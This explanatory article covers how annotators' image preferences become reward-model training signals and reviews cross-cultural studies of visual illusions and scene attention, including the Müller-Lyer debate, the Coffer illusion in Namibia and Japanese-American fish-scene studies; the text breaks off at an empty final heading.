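# Cultural differences in judging images, and whose judgments train multimodal AI

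## How judgments about pictures become a training signal

Multimodal AI systems handle images as well as text. A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words, and a text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Developers train both on very large collections of images and text, then adjust them using human judgments. People compare candidate outputs, such as two descriptions of one photograph or two pictures made from the same prompt, and pick the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices. Developers then use its scores to train other models, or to filter and rank their outputs.

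The annotator pool is the group of people a developer hired or recruited to make these choices for one dataset. They are far fewer than the users and need not resemble them. Psychologists have long studied whether people in different societies see pictures alike, and computer scientists have more recently studied whether they describe and rate pictures alike. When they don't, a reward model can apply one pool's judgments to outputs for users who would have judged differently. The size of this effect depends partly on the people involved and partly on the calculations used in training.

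### From a choice to a score

To improve image descriptions, a developer can have an annotator choose between two descriptions of a photograph. The photograph, the chosen description and the rejected one together form a preference pair. Preference data for generated images has the same structure, except that the input is a text prompt and the outputs are images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual training data as triples of a prompt, a preferred image and a dispreferred one. In both cases, the reward model is a function that takes an input and an output and returns a single number (*MSRL*, 2026).

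Annotators supply choices, though, and the number has to come from somewhere. Developers usually get it from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score s, and that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the score difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

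Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Conversely, if a share p of annotators chose A, the formula gives a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The developer hopes that the model will then also give sensible scores to the many outputs that no annotator saw.

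The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes no probability. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that a score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next. The formula also has no term for who made the choice.

In the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model being trained produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Painting with Words* (2025) describes training a model this way to write image descriptions, with one reward model for avoiding invented details and another for richness. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same process for a general vision-language model. Its annotators compared several candidate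 answers about an image, which the latest reward model had already ranked as initial guidance. ByteDance says this made annotation more consistent, but it could also pull new annotators towards the tastes of earlier ones.

Text-to-image models are trained the same way at larger scale. The company Arena runs a public site where users vote between two pictures without knowing which model made which. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on about 5 million of these votes, covering pictures from more than 100 models, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They then retrained the open model FLUX.2-dev using the reward model's score combined with automated checks on whether each picture contained what the prompt specified. The retrained model gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard, which on the usual Elo scale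 means it would be expected to beat the original about 60% of the time. When they optimised the preference score alone, the score kept rising while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse.

Not every developer uses pairs. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models for Alibaba's image model, one trained on pairs and one on scores from 1 to 5, and judged that the second led to better-looking pictures. They also trained a separate reward for portraits. Its scoring guide covers facial attractiveness, a criterion on which the choice of annotators probably matters as much as on any other.

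Reward models are also used to pick the best of several finished images and to choose which images go into a training set, according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026). The paper found that optimising against reward models shifted the apparent demographics of people in generated images, even when the prompt did not specify them.

### One photograph, two groups

A photograph of a market could have two accurate descriptions. Description A focuses on the seller, including her face, her hands and what she is weighing. Description B focuses on the setting, including the rows of stalls, the crowd and the street behind. Suppose 80% of people in group 1 prefer A, but only 30% of people in group 2 do.

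A developer recruits a pool that is 90% group 1. The share choosing A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the gap that fits this share is ln 3, or about 1.10, in favour of A. A second developer takes more care and recruits half the pool from each group. The share choosing A falls to 55%, and the gap shrinks to 0.20, still in favour of A.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the effect of training on such a gap when there are two possible outputs. If a share p of raters prefer an output, the ideal end point of training gives it a probability proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. The last column below applies this to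 the market photo, assuming that β is 0.1 and that the starting model writes A and B equally often.

| Who chose | Share choosing A | Score gap, A minus B | How often the trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% group 1, 10% group 2 | 75% | 1.10 | over 99.99% |
| Half group 1, half group 2 | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| Group 1 alone | 80% | 1.39 | over 99.99% |
| Group 2 alone | 30% | −0.85 | 0.02% |

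With β at 0.01, a model trained on the half-and-half pool also gives A almost every time. These figures are a limit, because real training runs stop short of the ideal end point. A system that generates both descriptions and keeps the higher-scoring one gives everyone A under either pool.

The balanced pool did very little for group 2. Its members still get A, the description that focuses on the seller, although 70% of them prefer B, which focuses on the setting. Recruiting more of them wouldn't produce a compromise. Once group 1 falls below 40% of the pool, B scores higher than A and everybody gets B, including the 80% of group 1 who prefer A. If users come equally from both groups, serving A to all of them gives 55% of people the description they prefer. Serving each group its own favourite would raise that to 75%, but it requires separate scores and a way to tell which group a user belongs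 to.

Real reward models take the prompt as input, so they can learn a different score for group 2 if that group writes in its own language and its members judged the outputs for prompts in that language. When both groups send the same request in the same words, the model gives an output the same score for both.

If a dataset doesn't record who cast each vote, a developer can't tell from the votes that two groups exist. A 75% share for A fits the mixture above, but it fits equally well a single population in which each person has a 75% chance of picking A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general proof that choices between two outputs cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more are necessary.

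Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ranks outputs exactly as the Borda count does. The Borda count is an old voting rule, which here orders candidates by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival. With more than two candidates, it favours outputs that nearly everybody finds acceptable over outputs that some people love and others dislike. A description written very much in one group's manner would therefore tend to lose to a blander one.

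### Measuring agreement

Developers know that annotators disagree, and often treat the disagreement as noise. In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple found that its graders differed on about 20–30% of a sample of preference data, mostly where the prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. For text-only training, it then selected the prompts on which the predicted judgments were most consistent. OpenAI screened the annotators themselves for InstructGPT, an early text model trained on human feedback. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), its designers tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

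A raw percentage flatters the annotators, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures of inter-rater agreement, such as Cohen's kappa for two raters or Fleiss' kappa for more, subtract that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, had people choose between detailed image descriptions and reported an agreement of 0.782 on 400 re-annotated cases. If that is a plain proportion and chance agreement was 50%, kappa is about 0.56. Weighted versions of kappa suit scales from 1 to 5 because they treat a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

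People often agree more when they choose between two items than when they rate each one, which is one reason developers collect pairwise comparisons. *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (2021) collected both kinds of judgment on descriptions of sounds from two datasets. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.18 and 0.23 for scores from 1 to 4, and 0.48 and 0.33 for pairwise choices. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, also found that people agreed more and worked faster when comparing image descriptions, though with only eight raters. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), however, representatives of three disability communities in Kenya and the United States judged generated pictures of people like themselves. They found it difficult to compare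 two pictures that failed in different ways, and the researchers used single ratings instead.

High agreement is also weaker evidence of quality than it looks. In the market photo example, two random people from group 1 make the same choice 68% of the time, two from group 2 do so 58% of the time, and one person from each group do so only 38% of the time. The lopsided pool therefore shows about 63% agreement, and the balanced pool about 51%, barely above chance. A developer who used agreement to choose between the two datasets would keep the lopsided one.

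Rank correlation is a related measure of whether two sets of scores put items in the same order. It runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two lists order alike minus the share they order differently. If two groups rank four pictures identically except for one swap of neighbours, five of the six pairs match and tau is 0.67. Spearman's coefficient, which uses differences in rank position, is 0.8 for the same lists. Neither measure reflects how high the scores are, so the correlation is still perfect if one group marks every picture a full point lower than the other. Researchers often correlate a model's scores with the average human rating, as Minni and colleagues did, so the correlation can be high even when one group's ratings differ from the average.

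### What a single choice can mean

An annotator who picks one description over another may be judging any of three things. The first is what the image shows, such as whether a cat is leaping or standing. The second is what matters in the image, such as the seller or the street. The third is what makes a description or picture good, which can depend on length, tone, beauty and anything else the annotator values. People can agree almost completely about the first and disagree about the other two.

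Cheng and colleagues came close to separating these in their instructions. They told annotators to judge precision (whether the description matched the image) and informativeness (how much of the key information it covered). In one example, a model described the figure in a mural as a woman, and another described it as possibly a deity or spiritual figure. The annotators preferred the second description as more informative, though the guidelines accepted the first as precise. Someone who knew the tradition might have found both descriptions too vague and wanted the figure named. The researchers attributed most of the remaining disagreement in their data to informativeness, because people differed over which parts of an image to emphasise. All the annotators were graduate students in natural language processing, so they disagreed even before a second culture was introduced.

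Groups can also differ at several points between the picture and the choice:

- **Vision.** The same lines or colours may look different, for instance in which of two lengths seems longer.
- **Attention.** People who see equally well may spend their time on different parts of a scene, and remember different parts afterwards.
- **Habits of reporting.** Two people may take in the same scene and still differ over what is worth saying, what to say first, and what is too obvious to mention. Their languages may push them too.
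- **Preference.** People who see, notice and report alike can still like different finished descriptions or pictures.

A preference pair records only which description a person chose. Someone in group 2 who chose the description of the setting may have looked longer at the stalls, or may have looked mostly at the seller and thought it rude to describe a stranger's face. The reward model learns the same thing either way, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to explain the vote. Evidence about one of these explanations can't be used to support another. For example, if speakers of a language mention backgrounds more often, it takes a different experiment to find out whether they see or remember backgrounds better.

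### Country, language and ethnicity as stand-ins

"Group 1" and "group 2" were simplifications. Researchers who study culture need an observable label for it, and they mostly use language or country. *CultureMINE* (2026) surveyed research on the cultural abilities of language systems and found that 72.8% of papers used language as the main stand-in for culture, 22.2% used geography, and 5% used something else. An earlier survey, *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), lists other demographic stand-ins, including ethnicity, religion, age and class, as well as topics such as food, kinship terms and etiquette.

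Country is the label whose weakness has been measured best. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire framework for cultural values, and found that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. The results suggested that professions and socio-economic classes may be better cultural units than nations. The questionnaires measured values, so the 80% figure can't simply be applied to judgments of pictures. The remaining 20% leaves room for national averages to differ, but a national average is a poor guide to what any one person in the country thinks.

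The labels also lump people together. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one test set for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single heading, and another for treating Arabic as equivalent to "Middle Eastern culture". Language labels can also split one person across groups, since a person may speak several languages. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) is less critical, calling such proxies "partial windows" that are still useful if read that way, which seems right for pictures as well.

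Recruiters don't sample a country's population at random, which further complicates comparisons between annotator pools. The graduate students who judged descriptions for Cheng and colleagues shared a profession and a level of schooling. They might well disagree with crowd workers in another country, but nationality would be only one of the differences between the two groups.

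## Visual illusions tested in different societies

Two people might judge a picture differently because it looks different to them. Psychologists and anthropologists have tested this with visual illusions for more than a century, because they can measure the error an illusion produces. If people in one society make the error and people in another don't, taste is unlikely to be the reason.

The best-known case is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889. It consists of two lines of equal length. The first has short fins at each end that spread away from the line. The second has fins that fold back over the line, as on a double-headed arrow. Most people see the first line as longer, even after measuring both.

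### The carpentered world

*The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (Segall, Campbell and Herskovits, 1968) summarises the method and results of a study in which fieldworkers showed illusions to 1,878 people in the United States and 14 other places, mostly in Africa, over six years in the 1950s and 1960s. For each illusion, the fieldworkers used a set of drawings in which the real difference between two lines varied. Each person picked the longer line in each drawing, and their score was the number of answers that followed the illusion. To limit misunderstandings, the researchers drew the lines in different colours, let people answer by colour or position, and began with a short comprehension test in which the differences were obvious.

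On the Müller-Lyer figure, the American and European samples gave significantly more answers that followed the illusion. The psychologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues later made these results famous. According to the sociologist Lisa Wade's account of their figures, one line had to be about a fifth longer before Americans saw the two as equal. Henrich's team could detect no effect in two groups, one of which was the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa.

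The difference was reversed for the horizontal-vertical illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than a level line of the same length. Many of the non-Western groups were more susceptible to it than Americans and Europeans. Segall and colleagues reasonably gave this reversal the most weight, since people who had misunderstood the task or were more careful shouldn't have scored lower on one illusion and higher on another.

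Segall and colleagues' main explanation was that people learn the Müller-Lyer illusion from living around carpentry. In the far corner of a room, the edges of the ceiling and floor spread away from the vertical line where the walls meet, like outward fins. On the near corner of a building, the edges of the roof and base run back from the vertical line, like folded fins. If two such lines cast images of equal length on the eye, the one in the far corner must be physically longer. Someone who grows up among right angles would learn to correct for distance automatically, and would wrongly do the same with a flat drawing. They also thought experience with pictures could contribute, because it teaches people to read flat lines as a scene with depth.

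Henrich and colleagues used the illusion as a leading example in their 2010 argument that psychologists rely too heavily on "WEIRD" participants, meaning people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They described the illusion as "a kind of culturally evolved by-product".

### Guppies, dots and restored sight

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly false. They present five lines of evidence against their main target, the claim that particular surroundings create the illusion and that most people in history would therefore never have seen it.

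Many animals are susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion, including guppies, pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons. In one experiment, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the lines were equal but had fins, they chose the line with outward fins. Captive animals also live among right angles, but this may not explain the effect. The guppies grew up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants and could only have seen its corners from the inside, yet inward and outward fins both affected them. British pet dogs, which live in houses with many right angles, showed no illusion in the one study that tested them.

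Natural landscapes contain the same regularity that the carpentry explanation attributes to buildings. Howe and Purves (2005) used a laser scanner to record the distance to every point in photographs of grass, trees and gentle slopes. They looked for places where the image matched a line with fins and checked the size of the physical thing behind it. Where the fins pointed outward, the physical thing tended to be longer. The pattern was equally strong when they added scenes with buildings. If people learn the illusion from their surroundings, most of the groups in the 1960s study could have learned it from the hills and grassland where they lived.

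The effect doesn't depend on straight lines either. It survives when semicircles replace the fins, when only dots remain, and when the figure consists of faces turned towards or away from each other. Amir and Firestone accept that this argument is narrower than the others, since it counts only against explanations that depend on lines and angles.

People can also feel the illusion by touch. Suzuki and Arashida (1992) had blindfolded participants trace raised lines with a finger. One line had to be 30% longer than the other before the two felt equal, compared with 28% when participants looked at the figure. A fingertip doesn't receive a flat projection of a distant corner, so it isn't obvious how the explanation based on rooms and buildings could apply to touch. People blind from birth feel the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people do.

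The last line of evidence comes from nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who had had dense cataracts in both eyes since birth. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye. The patch came off two days later, and researchers tested the children soon afterwards. All nine showed the illusion on every version of the figure. Henrich and colleagues objected that the sample was tiny, the measure crude and the children's earlier sight uncertain. Amir and Firestone reply that nine guessing children would all lean the same way only once in 512 tries, and that before surgery the children could see at most light, dark and some movement. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* reports that two more children, tested 4–6 days after their operations, were also susceptible to length illusions, including the Müller-Lyer.

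These findings make it very hard to believe that carpentry creates the illusion, but they are weaker evidence about whether surroundings can change its strength. In *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion*, children with visual impairments from birth showed a stronger illusion than other children did, and it was weaker in those who were older or had used low-vision aids. So the illusion's strength may well depend on experience, but here more visual experience went with a weaker illusion, the opposite of what the carpentry explanation predicts.

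### The old field data

If the illusion is innate, the differences between societies in the 1960s need another explanation. Amir and Firestone reexamined the original field reports and found that the differences were much less orderly than they appear in textbooks.

The anthropologist W.H.R. Rivers had tested the Müller-Lyer illusion decades earlier. His first results, published in 1901, fit the carpentry explanation because Murray Islanders in the Torres Strait showed a weaker effect than English adults. He then built a better instrument and used it in southern India. The Toda, who herded animals, showed a weaker effect than the English, but the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the forest, showed the largest effect of any group. Amir and Firestone reanalyzed his summary table with modern statistics and found that the two forest groups differed significantly from the Toda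 but not from the English. The safest reading is that forest dwellers were no less susceptible than the English, which is already a problem for the carpentry explanation.

Other researchers found similar exceptions. In South Africa, rural Xhosa participants were more susceptible than urban Xhosa participants, and about as susceptible as white students.

Susceptibility in the 1960s study doesn't match how carpentered people's surroundings were either. The three least susceptible groups were the San, the Bété farmers of Ivory Coast and labourers at a South African gold mine. The San lived in simple curved shelters, but the Bété had rectangular houses with rectangular doors and windows, and the miners worked in a thoroughly man-made environment. The Zulu mostly lived in round huts, yet they were slightly more susceptible than average. The researchers described only the Zulu and the San as living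 in circular houses.

Amir and Firestone also criticise the data collection and analysis. Interpreters had to translate the instructions, and some fieldworkers weren't sure what participants had been told. One admitted to an impulse to correct people who gave unexpected answers. The researchers also left out participants whose answers looked confused, in some places more than half of them. With everyone included, the Zulu would have scored closer to the Western samples.

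Segall and colleagues repeated the analysis with all 1,878 people, including those they had excluded, and got substantially the same results, so the exclusions probably didn't create the overall gap. The translation problem is harder to dismiss, because it affected only the non-Western sites. Amir and Firestone argue that it should produce a reliable illusion in the West and irregular results everywhere else, which is roughly what the study found. This explanation fits the Müller-Lyer scores well but fits the horizontal-vertical illusion less well, because confusion alone wouldn't obviously make non-Western groups more susceptible to it.

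### Circles and rectangles in Namibia

More recent evidence for cultural differences comes from other illusions. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, compared urban participants from the UK and US with people in a developing town and in rural villages in Namibia. The villagers were Himba, a semi-nomadic people whose traditional homes are round huts.

The most striking result involves the Coffer illusion, a design by the vision scientist Anthony Norcia. It looks like rows of sunken rectangular panels, but it also contains 16 circles, which most first-time viewers miss, according to Scientific American's *Illusion of the Week*. The researchers asked participants what they saw, and then whether they could see any other shapes. blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025) gives the breakdown:

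| Sample | Only rectangles | Rectangles, then circles | Circles, then rectangles | Only circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US | 81% | about 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Namibian town | not reported | 13% | 67% | 19% |
| Himba villages | under 2% | under 3% | 48% | 48% |

In the team's preprint on this figure, *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of the UK and US participants saw rectangles first or exclusively, and 96% of the villagers saw circles first or exclusively. The team suggests that exposure to right angles may explain the difference.

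The results from the town fit that explanation less well. Its residents live among more rectangular structures than the villagers do, but 86% of them still saw circles first. The two groups differed more in whether they saw both shapes. About half of the villagers saw only circles, compared with 19% of the townspeople, most of whom saw both. Perhaps many of the townspeople grew up in villages, or perhaps something other than architecture matters. Town, village and Western participants presumably also differ in schooling, language and time spent with printed images and screens. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* points out that more research would be needed before attributing the difference to the shape of people's buildings.

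The Coffer figure was one of six illusions in the study, according to the *Science* news report *Culture literally changes how we see the world* (Rogers, 2025). On four of the six, the villagers' answers differed overwhelmingly from those of the UK and US participants, and the townspeople's answers fell in between. One figure contained wavy lines that look like zigzags to most people in industrialised countries, and another contained parallel lines that seem to slant. Most villagers saw both sets of lines as they are. The blog post *Culture literally changes how we see the world. Really!* (2025) quotes more of Rogers's account.

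Kroupin and colleagues say these results directly challenge Amir and Firestone, and call for a major research programme on how culture shapes vision. They argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion was too narrow a test, and that larger differences appear in effects researchers had assumed were universal, such as seeing partly hidden shapes as complete. They don't defend the carpentry explanation of the illusion. In their Coffer preprint, they also point out that laboratory animals live in cages and aquaria full of right angles, the objection Amir and Firestone tried to meet with the guppies.

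### What participants may have been answering

A participant's answer depends on how they interpret the question as well as on what they see. When asked whether two lines are straight, one person may report how the lines look, while another may report whether they think the lines were drawn straight. People who have seen illusions at school or online know that the researcher is asking how the figure looks. Someone new to such tests may try to give the correct answer, and would then seem immune to the illusion. Rivers similarly thought that some of the differences he found came from how people approached the task.

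In other work by Kroupin's team, most Himba participants used specific words for shapes such as rectangles, although researchers have often written that the Himba have no words for geometric shapes. Translation is therefore a smaller problem for the Coffer figure than that claim suggests. Some answers were still hard to classify. One villager saw circles but said that she recognised "houses" in the picture. The huts in her village are round, so "houses" could be a name for the circles.

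Bressan and Kramer (2021), in *Most Findings Obtained With Untimed Visual Illusions Are Confounded*, found that some illusions, but not all, weaken the longer people look at them. If one group looks for longer in an untimed test, a difference in patience can be mistaken for a difference in vision.

Familiarity with print is another possible explanation for the differences between societies. PsyPost's *carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* reports that a large, controlled study found no evidence that literacy affects whether people see illusions. Experience with drawings and diagrams, which people can have without learning to read, could still have an effect.

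None of these explanations easily accounts for a swing from 97% rectangles to 96% circles. They are more plausible for the wavy and slanting lines, where "the lines are straight" could mean two things.

### Seeing an illusion and choosing a reading

The Coffer pattern also differs from the other figures because it contains both rectangles and circles, so reporting either shape is correct. In the slanting-line figures, the lines are parallel, and a person who says they slant is wrong. The Namibian results for those figures therefore concern whether a group experiences the illusion at all, while the Coffer results concern which shape people see first. About half of the villagers reported rectangles at some point, so these villagers were clearly able to see them.

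Amir and Firestone suggest that culture may influence how people see ambiguous pictures by affecting what they attend to, much like the reported tendency of East Asian viewers to take in more of a scene's background. They think cultural differences are more likely to be found in attention than in basic vision. On their view, the Coffer result could be real without showing that culture alters basic visual processing.

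For an annotator who has to say what an image shows, the interpretation they see first probably matters more than their susceptibility to illusions of length. Few image descriptions depend on whether one line is slightly longer than another, so differences in susceptibility would mainly affect tasks such as comparing lengths in a diagram. But if a model described the Coffer pattern as a grid of circles, an annotator like the four in five UK and US participants who never reported a circle could reject the description as an invention. A reward model trained on that choice would learn to penalise an accurate answer. Such errors are more likely with ornament, logos and abstract art than with photographs, few of which are as ambiguous as a figure designed to hide its circles.

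## Underwater scenes described by Japanese and North American viewers

Amir and Firestone expected culture to affect what people attend to more than how they see. The best-known evidence for this is a 2001 study in which the psychologists Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed Japanese and American students short animated underwater scenes and asked them to report what they had seen. The Americans concentrated on the large, bright, fast-moving fish. The Japanese students mentioned these fish too, but said much more about the water, plants, rocks and small animals around them.

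Other researchers have since tracked viewers' eyes, changed the task and tested people in more countries. Their results conflict, apparently in part because some researchers asked people to describe a scene while others only asked them to look at it.

### The fish study

According to Masuda's page *The "Michigan Fish"*, the students watched each of eight scenes twice, for just under 20 seconds each time, and then reported what they remembered. Coders split the reports into the smallest meaningful pieces, roughly word by word, and labelled each piece as foreground or background. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014) reused this scheme in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?* and gave examples. "Red fish was swimming around" contains a colour, an object and a behaviour, all in the foreground. In a Japanese sentence meaning that fish were swimming in blue water, the words for "blue" and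 "in the water" count as background.

Summaries of the study differ on how much more background information the Japanese students gave than the North Americans, with figures ranging from 50% to 70%. *Cultural variation in eye movements during scene perception* (Chua, Boland and Nisbett, 2005) gives 60%. *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall* (Tajima and Duffield, 2010) gives about 50% for the background and around 70% for inert objects, so the summaries probably differ partly because they count different things. CUNY's textbook chapter *Culture and Vision* adds that Japanese students were twice as likely to describe relationships, such as a frog climbing on weeds.

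In *East, West cultures may see things differently, says ISR researcher*, Nisbett told The University Record that Americans usually began by mentioning a large fish in the foreground, perhaps a trout swimming to the right, while Japanese students usually began by saying there was a lake or a pond.

Masuda and Nisbett then tested the students' memory by showing them objects from the scenes, some against the original background and some against a different one, and asking whether they had seen each object before. In a follow-up, students looked at still pictures of animals for five seconds each and rated how much they liked each animal. The two groups recognised the animals equally well on their original backgrounds. New backgrounds caused both groups to make mistakes, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the background, and the Japanese students made more. Masuda and Nisbett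 interpreted this to mean that the Japanese students had stored the animal and its surroundings together.

### Analytic and holistic attention

Nisbett and Masuda use these results to support a much broader theory in *Culture and Point of View* (2007), a reprint of a 2003 article. They propose that Westerners lean towards analytic attention and East Asians towards holistic attention. Analytic attention means picking out a prominent object, examining its properties and categorising it. Holistic attention means taking in the whole scene and the relationships within it. They use "East Asians" to mean people from China and the countries it strongly influenced, including Japan and Korea.

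Nisbett and Masuda explain the difference mainly by how people live together. In their account, East Asians live in complex networks of prescribed roles and have to keep track of context to get along, while Westerners live more independently and can focus on an object and what they want from it. Nisbett and Masuda think children learn these habits early. When playing with a toy truck, American mothers tend to point out its wheels, while Japanese mothers are more likely to say that the wall says "ouch" when the truck hits it. Nisbett and Masuda also trace the contrast back to ancient Greek and Chinese philosophy, a claim that is much harder to test.

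In all of the researchers' studies that included Asian Americans, they scored between Asians and European Americans, usually closer to European Americans. If that is right, where annotators grew up may predict what they pay attention to better than their ancestry does.

Tajima and Duffield object that the theory is a set of unexplained correlations, since nobody has said how a preference for formal logic would make a person less sensitive to backgrounds. But even if the theory's history is wrong, Japanese and American students still described the same fish videos differently.

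### Where people look

Chua and colleagues recorded eye movements to test whether such differences begin with where people look or arise later, in memory or reporting. They recruited 25 European American and 27 Chinese graduate students at the University of Michigan, matched by age and field of study, and obtained usable eye data from 21 of the European Americans and 24 of the Chinese students. Each student saw 36 pictures of a single animal or object, such as a plane or a boat, against a detailed background. Each picture appeared for three seconds, and the students rated aloud how much they liked it from 1 to 7.

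The Americans looked at the object 118 milliseconds sooner on average than the Chinese students, a gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3. The Americans also looked at the object for longer at a time, while the Chinese students looked at more points in the background. The groups didn't differ in the first 300 to 400 milliseconds. After that, the Americans favoured the object for most of a second, while the Chinese students never favoured it.

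In a later memory test, the Chinese students had more trouble recognising objects on new backgrounds, as the Japanese students had in 2001. Chua and colleagues concluded that the difference in gaze probably underlies the difference in memory. But according to a footnote in their paper, only two of 18 correlations between eye movements and memory came close to significance, and neither was easy to interpret. With groups this small, they could have missed a moderate link, but the data don't show that the difference in gaze caused the difference in memory.

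According to another footnote, which may matter more to people who collect ratings, the Chinese students gave the pictures an average liking score of 4.64 and the Americans gave them 4.16. If a developer mixed raw scores from two such groups, a picture rated by more of the Chinese students would look better for that reason alone.

Later studies haven't consistently reproduced the gaze result. *Cultural Adaptation of Visual Attention* (Ueda and Komiya, 2012) reports that Evans and colleagues (2009) failed to reproduce it using the same pictures and procedure as Chua's team. Rayner and colleagues (2007) also found very little cultural difference, using scenes with several objects of interest. The pictures may explain part of this conflict. *Culture Modulates Eye-Movements to Visual Novelty* (Goh, Tan and Park, 2009) reports that the scenes in Rayner's set with one central object produced results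 more like Chua's. But this can't explain the failure by Evans and colleagues, who used Chua's own pictures.

Goh and colleagues did find a difference when people simply watched. They showed 16 white American students in Illinois and 15 Chinese Singaporean students in Singapore pictures in which the object, the background or both kept changing. The Americans' gaze rested on an object for 254 milliseconds at a time, compared with 170 for the Singaporeans, but it also rested longer on backgrounds. Overall, the two groups looked at the objects about equally often, and the Singaporeans' eyes moved more often between object and background. So part of the result is a difference in how quickly the students shifted their gaze, rather than a preference for objects.

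Results have been more consistent for faces. In *Differences in Sequential Eye Movement Behavior between Taiwanese and American Viewers*, Lee, Greene and colleagues (2016) asked 22 students in Taiwan and 19 in Detroit to judge the emotion of a cartoon character standing among four others. The Taiwanese students first looked away from the central face after about 1.6 seconds, and the Americans after 2.4. The Taiwanese students' gaze also covered an area more than 50% larger. But after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the groups didn't differ reliably in the share of time they spent looking at the surrounding faces. The two sites also used different eye trackers.

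### Watching and describing

Senzaki and colleagues suspected that the task could explain some of these conflicts. They remade the fish videos with stronger colours and sudden movements, so that the fish would attract any viewer's attention. Then they showed eight videos, each about 25 seconds long, to students at the University of Alberta in Canada and Kobe University in Japan, and recorded how long each person looked at the fish and at the background.

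In the first study, 35 European Canadians and 34 Japanese students watched the videos with no further instructions. Both groups spent most of their time on the fish, and how they divided their time between fish and background did not differ reliably (p = 0.15). Nationality accounted for about 3% of the variation in that division left unexplained by other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared).

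In the second study, 31 Canadians and 35 Japanese students saw the same videos, but knew beforehand that they would have to describe each one in as much detail as possible for a full minute. This time the Canadians looked at the fish for longer and the Japanese students looked at the background for longer, although everyone still looked mostly at the fish. Nationality accounted for about 24% of the variation on the same measure. The average distance between one point of gaze and the next was about the same in both groups, so the Japanese students weren't simply scanning more widely.

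Canadians and Japanese students said about the same amount in total, but the Canadians said more about the fish and the Japanese students said more about the background. Across the eight videos, Canadians mentioned the fish in their first sentence an average of 4.9 times and the background 2.7 times. Japanese students mentioned the fish 3.1 times and the background 4.6 times.

Two results can fall on either side of a significance threshold by chance, so the unclear result in the first study and the clear one in the second don't by themselves show that describing the scenes made the difference. Senzaki and colleagues therefore combined the data and tested whether the cultural difference itself had changed between the studies. It had (p < 0.02), but this change accounted for only about 4% of the variation. This is decent evidence that the task had an effect, but much weaker evidence than one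 would infer from the contrast between 3% and 24%.

The comparison is also uncertain because these were two separate studies, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to watch or describe. The universities, videos and equipment were the same, but the second group of students could have differed from the first in some way nobody measured. The exaggerated fish may also have hidden a difference among people who only watched, by drawing most of their gaze away from the background. But the fish can't be the whole explanation, because the difference appeared in the second study with the same fish.

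Most of the change came from the Japanese students, who looked at the fish less when they had to give a description. The Canadians looked at the fish for about the same time in both studies. Both groups looked at the background more when they expected to describe it.

### Which came first

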